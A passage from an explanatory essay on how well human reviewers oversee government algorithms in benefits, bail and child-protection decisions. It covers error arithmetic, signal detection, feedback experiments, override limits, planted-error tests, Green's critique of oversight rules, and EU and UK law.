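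The result changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose all 10,000 outputs are recommendations to stop a benefit, and 1 per cent are wrong. Review saves 60 people from wrongly losing a benefit and lets 198 others keep money they aren't entitled to. Review is worthwhile if wrongly stopping a benefit does more than 3.3 times as much harm as wrongly paying one.

When the outputs are all recommendations to pay, the reviewers' mistakes are wrongful refusals. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, review does more good than harm only when over 14 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. This is an argument for arrangements like Canada's, where software can approve an applicant's eligibility but only an officer can refuse.

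### Vigilance and skill

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat review as a signal detection task, like deciding whether a blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. The theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, called d′, from her readiness to reverse an output:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 98 per cent becomes about 2. The reviewers in the example have a d′ of 2.3. If their ability stayed the same and only their readiness to reverse outputs changed, the results would be:

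| Readiness to reverse | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs reversed | Errors left, if 500 outputs were wrong | Errors left, if 100 outputs were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | 10% | about 1,030 | about 1,010 |
| As in the example | 60% | 2% | 390 | 238 |
| Low | 39% | 0.5% | about 350 | about 110 |
| Very low | 22% | 0.1% | about 400 | about 90 |

Telling these reviewers to be more vigilant would help them catch more of the algorithm's errors, but they would also reverse more correct outputs, and the total number of wrong decisions would more than double. When an algorithm is nearly always right, reviewers should reverse it only on strong evidence. To catch more errors without reversing more correct outputs, they need to be better at telling the two apart (a higher d′), which usually requires better information.

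*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poor attention, motivation and training among the reasons reviewers miss signs of a problem. It adds that how reviewers interpret those signs depends partly on how bad they think the consequences of an error or an intervention would be.

### Choosing which cases people review

An agency can improve on these figures by reviewing only the doubtful cases. Suppose it can identify 2,000 outputs, out of 10,000, that contain 400 of the 500 errors. If reviewers see only those 2,000, they correct 240 errors, miss 160 and create 32. Another 100 errors remain in the unreviewed outputs, so the total is 292, compared with 390 when they review everything. If the office has 1,500 staff hours, reviewers can also spend 45 minutes on each case instead of nine, which may be long enough to ring an employer.

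It is difficult to know which cases are doubtful. An algorithm's confidence is one guide, but it can be high even when the algorithm is wrong, for example when it matches two people with similar names. Missing data and conflicting records are other warning signs. The agency should also review a random sample of the remaining 8,000. A sample of 400 would normally contain about five errors. If a change in the law raised the error rate to 10 per cent, the sample would contain about 40, and reviewers would probably notice.

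Experiments offer little guidance on this division of work, because a person made the final decision in almost all the systems in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. The case for selective review therefore rests mainly on arithmetic, and an agency would need to check that its own doubtful cases contain most of the errors.

### Judging first, prompts and explanations

An office can ask an official to record her own judgement before it shows her the tool's advice. The office can then see how often the advice changes her mind, which the one-button screen in Catalonia's prisons does not allow. It is less clear whether recording a judgement first makes the final decision more accurate.

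Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten sets of experimental data on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting false headlines and predicting rearrest. When people's own answer conflicted with the AI's, they kept theirs in 80 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was right. In some of the experiments, including the one on rearrest, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Answering first may protect an official from bad advice, but it may also make her reluctant to abandon a mistake. The analysis doesn't isolate the effect of answering first, so it can't show which matters more.

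Another remedy is a prompt that makes the official stop and think before she accepts the advice. "Are you sure?" may make her more suspicious without giving her any new information (the first row of the table). A better prompt would be "Which document confirms the claimant's address?", because she then has to look for a fact that could reveal a mistake. A request for a reason can easily become a formality, as it could in Kentucky's bail courts.

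Explaining an algorithm's advice has done less than hoped to help people spot its errors. Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviews the evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). In some studies, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its errors. *Beyond AI advice* found that explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Expert dermatologists, for instance, were no more accurate when the advice came with an explanation.

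Even if an explanation doesn't help the official, it can help the person affected to correct a mistake, as it could have helped Bismillah Bee in Telangana.

### Telling officials how their cases turned out

People may need to learn when an explanation is a good guide, which they can't do without being told whether the AI was right. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review, comparing experiments that gave people the correct answer after each case with experiments that did not. The figures below are Hedges' g for synergy, so a positive number means people with AI did better than either alone. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent credible intervals, which show how uncertain each estimate is.

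| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its answer | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The clearest result is that explanations without feedback were associated with worse performance than the better of the person or the algorithm alone. Combining explanations with feedback looks promising, but that estimate comes from only 24 effects and its range includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

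Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback, and none randomly varied it, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. The pattern held, though, when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the other factors in the original review. They also found, in three studies with data on individual trials, that people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had useful signals to learn from.

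Unlike an experimenter, a court can't give immediate feedback on every case. A bail judge may wait months to hear whether a defendant came back. A list of missed court dates would show her only the mistakes she made by being lenient, which might make her harsher. A fairer report would also show how many of the people she released came to court, and how her results compare with those of colleagues who release the same share of defendants.

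A benefit office can do better because it can check both refusals and payments. It can investigate a random sample of each and tell each official what it found. This costs money, but the office can also use the sample to estimate p.

### A second person instead of advice

*Beyond AI advice* proposes not showing the official the AI's answer at all. In the "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI each judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges without the AI's help, breaks the tie. If each person is right with probability a, the AI is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability:

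a × m + a² × (1 − m) + a × m × (1 − a)

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where both people are right and the AI is wrong, and where the AI and the second person are right and the first person is wrong. If each person is right 80 per cent of the time (a) and the AI is right 85 per cent of the time (m), the combined accuracy is about 91 per cent, higher than that of a person or the AI alone.

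Real errors are not independent, because a case that misleads one person often misleads another. The researchers therefore combined real answers that 1,229 people had given without help. The full data included over 41,000 judgements, some of them made with advice. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

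The gain came from using good advice more often. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the first person and was right. People who received its advice switched to the right answer in about seven of these, while the tie-breaker chose it in about 15. In another 13 cases, the AI disagreed and was wrong. People with advice kept the right answer in about ten of these, while the tie-breaker chose it in about six. So the tree suits an AI that is usually right, but these figures suggest that an agency that mainly wants protection from the AI's mistakes would do better to let officials see the advice.

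Using a second person to settle disagreements with the algorithm also requires more staff, since between 22 and 49 per cent of cases went to one. In the data, a skilled tie-breaker improved results considerably, while a weak one made them slightly worse than ordinary advice did, so an office could reserve its best people for these cases. If people are hardly better than chance, as with the fake hotel reviews, adding another person is a poor way to settle a disagreement with a good algorithm.

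Only one of the ten datasets, on rearrest, resembles the decisions public bodies make, and its participants were online workers reading short profiles. The researchers also assembled the trees from existing answers, so they could not observe how officials would behave if they knew a colleague might settle the case.

When the decision is a number, an office can average the two judgements instead. If an official values a house's annual rent at 4 million francs and a formula values it at 8 million, the average is 6 million, and the errors partly cancel if one value was too low and the other too high. Berger and colleagues describe synergy as well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically. In Dakar, however, adding the officials' valuations to the property formula barely improved it.

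### Limiting the number of overrides

If most overrides do harm, an agency might limit how many each official can make. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, use a mathematical model to work out how a caseworker should spend a fixed number of them. She should override only when the gain from doing so today exceeds the value of keeping the override for later:

value of keeping an override = expected future gain with k overrides left − expected future gain with k − 1 left

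Suppose a caseworker can use one override over two days, and each day there is a 50 per cent chance that the recommendation is right. Correcting a wrong recommendation gives the family between 5 and 7 units of benefit, or 6 on average. Saving the override until tomorrow is worth only 3 on average, so she should use it on the first wrong recommendation. Now suppose that 95 per cent of corrections are worth 2 units and 5 per cent are worth 100, because they prevent a disaster. Saving the override is now worth about 3.5 on average, so she should pass up a correction worth 2 today and wait.

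Pokharel and colleagues prove that, in their model, only the shape of this distribution affects how often she should override. Multiplying every gain by ten would make no difference. Their result suggests that staff in a child-protection office, where a few mistakes can be catastrophic, should save overrides for exceptional cases, whereas an office where all mistakes are about equally serious has less reason to limit them.

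The researchers compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there did not have an algorithm, so the researchers inferred a standard rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides. When more people had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to deny a place to a household that the rule would have placed there. The odds of a departure from the rule were also about 24 per cent higher on Mondays than later in the week. Staff may have been using up their discretion early, or Monday's cases may have been more unusual after a weekend's wait.

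None of this tests a limit on overrides. The model also assumes that the caseworker knows how much each override will help, while most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could not tell which of their overrides would help at all. A limit might improve such judges' results by preventing some of their mistakes. It would also restrict the minority who beat the algorithm, and it would be dangerous during a software fault, when officials need to override far more often. A person whose case came up after the official had run out of overrides would have good reason to complain.

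A less strict limit on officials is to require them to choose from a short list of plausible answers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites evidence that this improves accuracy in certain tasks. Such a list wouldn't help much when the only options are to grant or refuse, since cutting it to one answer would automate the decision.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

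An agency can measure h directly by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Waiting for natural errors takes too long when they are rare. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, an official who reviews 1,000 cases will have only about ten errors to catch, and nobody may ever find the ones she missed.

A reviewer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors has a measured h of 60 per cent but, allowing for chance, her true rate could be anywhere between about 46 and 74 per cent. That range is too wide for ranking staff, though an agency could combine the results for a whole office. The test must also include outputs that the agency has confirmed to be correct, so that it can measure f. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

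The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a false match between two people with similar names, because obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are. The agency must also ensure that no planted error stops a real person's payment. Such tests might also keep reviewers alert, which is plausible but has not been shown in public offices. Allegheny County's accidental faulty scores came closest to such a test.

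### Time, authority and elections

None of these designs will work if the reviewer has no time to use them. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green points to tight schedules and large numbers of cases in Google's reviews of decisions to ban Gmail accounts. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that a reviewer in an American federal agency may satisfy a rule on paper without the time, information, expertise or support to challenge the system. It is an opinion article without data, but a similar problem arose in Haryana, where officials could see that a pensioner was alive and still failed to restore his pension.

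The article also argues that somebody must have the power to suspend a system. A reviewer who finds the same error in 20 files can correct those 20, but she can't help people whose files went to her colleagues. She needs a way to report the pattern to someone who can stop the software while staff investigate.

Making officials answer for their decisions might encourage care. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested one form of this accountability in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, comparing bail judges who faced a competitive election with colleagues who did not. The online appendix describes 38,953 hearings before 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the judges were up for re-election in 2017. Across the whole period, judges released 67 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining.

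Just before the election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Soon afterwards, they returned to their usual decisions. Misconduct before trial changed little, and the researchers conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

The judges seem to have become more cautious rather than more accurate. Following a recommendation to detain protects a judge from the kind of mistake voters are more likely to hear about. Still, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, because the algorithm recommended detaining only 20 per cent of defendants. If judges had detained an extra tenth of that group, they would have jailed 2 more of every 100 defendants, and misconduct could have fallen by at most two percentage points.

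The result suggests that any incentive that punishes only one kind of error is risky. If a manager disciplines staff for overrides that go wrong, but never for accepting a bad recommendation, staff will make fewer overrides, including justified ones. Reviewing a random sample of all decisions, including those where the official agreed with the algorithm, would be fairer.

### Green's case against oversight rules

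Green doubts that better working conditions would be enough. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some restricted decisions made solely by a computer, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

His empirical objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's output, and their overrides often make decisions worse. In London, for example, police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

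His political objection is that oversight rules can lead people to accept a flawed system. Wisconsin's Supreme Court approved the use of COMPAS scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges would use their discretion. Allegheny County argued that its child-protection tool would have few harmful side effects because staff could use their own judgement. If such assurances are wrong, the public gets a false sense of security. The agency and the software vendor can also blame the official for failing to catch an error, though she may have had little chance of catching it.

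Green would therefore shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply to Green is that the evidence is more mixed than he suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* cites cases where people caught a system's errors, and argues that researchers should find out which conditions make this possible. Green himself acknowledges one such case, in Allegheny. In the later Colorado trial, teams with a score probably protected children better than teams without one. His empirical claim is therefore too sweeping if it means that human review never works, but it is a fair warning against assuming that review will work.

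Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that lawmakers place people in these systems carelessly, but they want the law to regulate person and machine together, drawing on lessons from the engineering of systems that people operate. They also point out that people can play many roles. An official might be there to hear a claimant's side or to take responsibility for a decision, even if she doesn't make it more accurate. That is a good reason to keep her, provided the agency doesn't claim that she also catches errors.

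Green's remedy is hard to apply because an agency can't easily show that oversight works before it has tried the system with its own staff. Amsterdam dealt with this by running a limited pilot of Smart Check, which it dropped when the results were poor. An agency that rejects a tool goes back to relying on officials alone, whose predictions were less accurate than those of structured tools in the comparisons that Viljoen and colleagues pooled. It should test those officials by the same standard.

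These replies don't answer his political objection, because a reviewer can be good at her job and still approve the results of a bad rule. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls this the "oversight fallacy". He argues that agentic systems make it worse, since officials see only the results of earlier choices about what the system should aim for. His main example is an imaginary city, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. But Robodebt fits his description well, since a careful reviewer applying the averaging rule would have approved the same unlawful debts. Santoro proposes limits on what a system may pursue, which data it may use and when it may act alone. These limits would apply before any case reached a reviewer.

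### What the law asks of reviewers

Human review remains the usual legal safeguard. Spatola describes it as the default in American policy too, from a White House framework to state bills. European and British rules are more specific.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that assess people for public benefits or help judges. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to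 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right not to face a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or they have explicitly agreed. European regulators have said that a token gesture by an official doesn't count as human involvement. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". It also allows more automated decisions than before, as long as people can learn about them, respond, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

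The requirements for competence and authority fit the evidence fairly well, since an official who can't understand or change a decision can't correct it. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Article 14 also does not mention the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, which reduced people's accuracy more than accepting bad advice did in *Beyond AI advice*. The bail judges always had the power to override, and about nine in ten of them did worse than the algorithm.

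None of these laws sets a minimum time for each case or specifies how many errors a reviewer should catch. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the problem this creates for regulators. Using a checklist takes few resources but may lead them to approve ineffective review, while testing real reviewers takes many resources and has to cover many different settings. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a benefit office has trained its staff and installed an override button, but she would have to give the staff a test case to learn whether they would notice that a claimant's address is a hostel.
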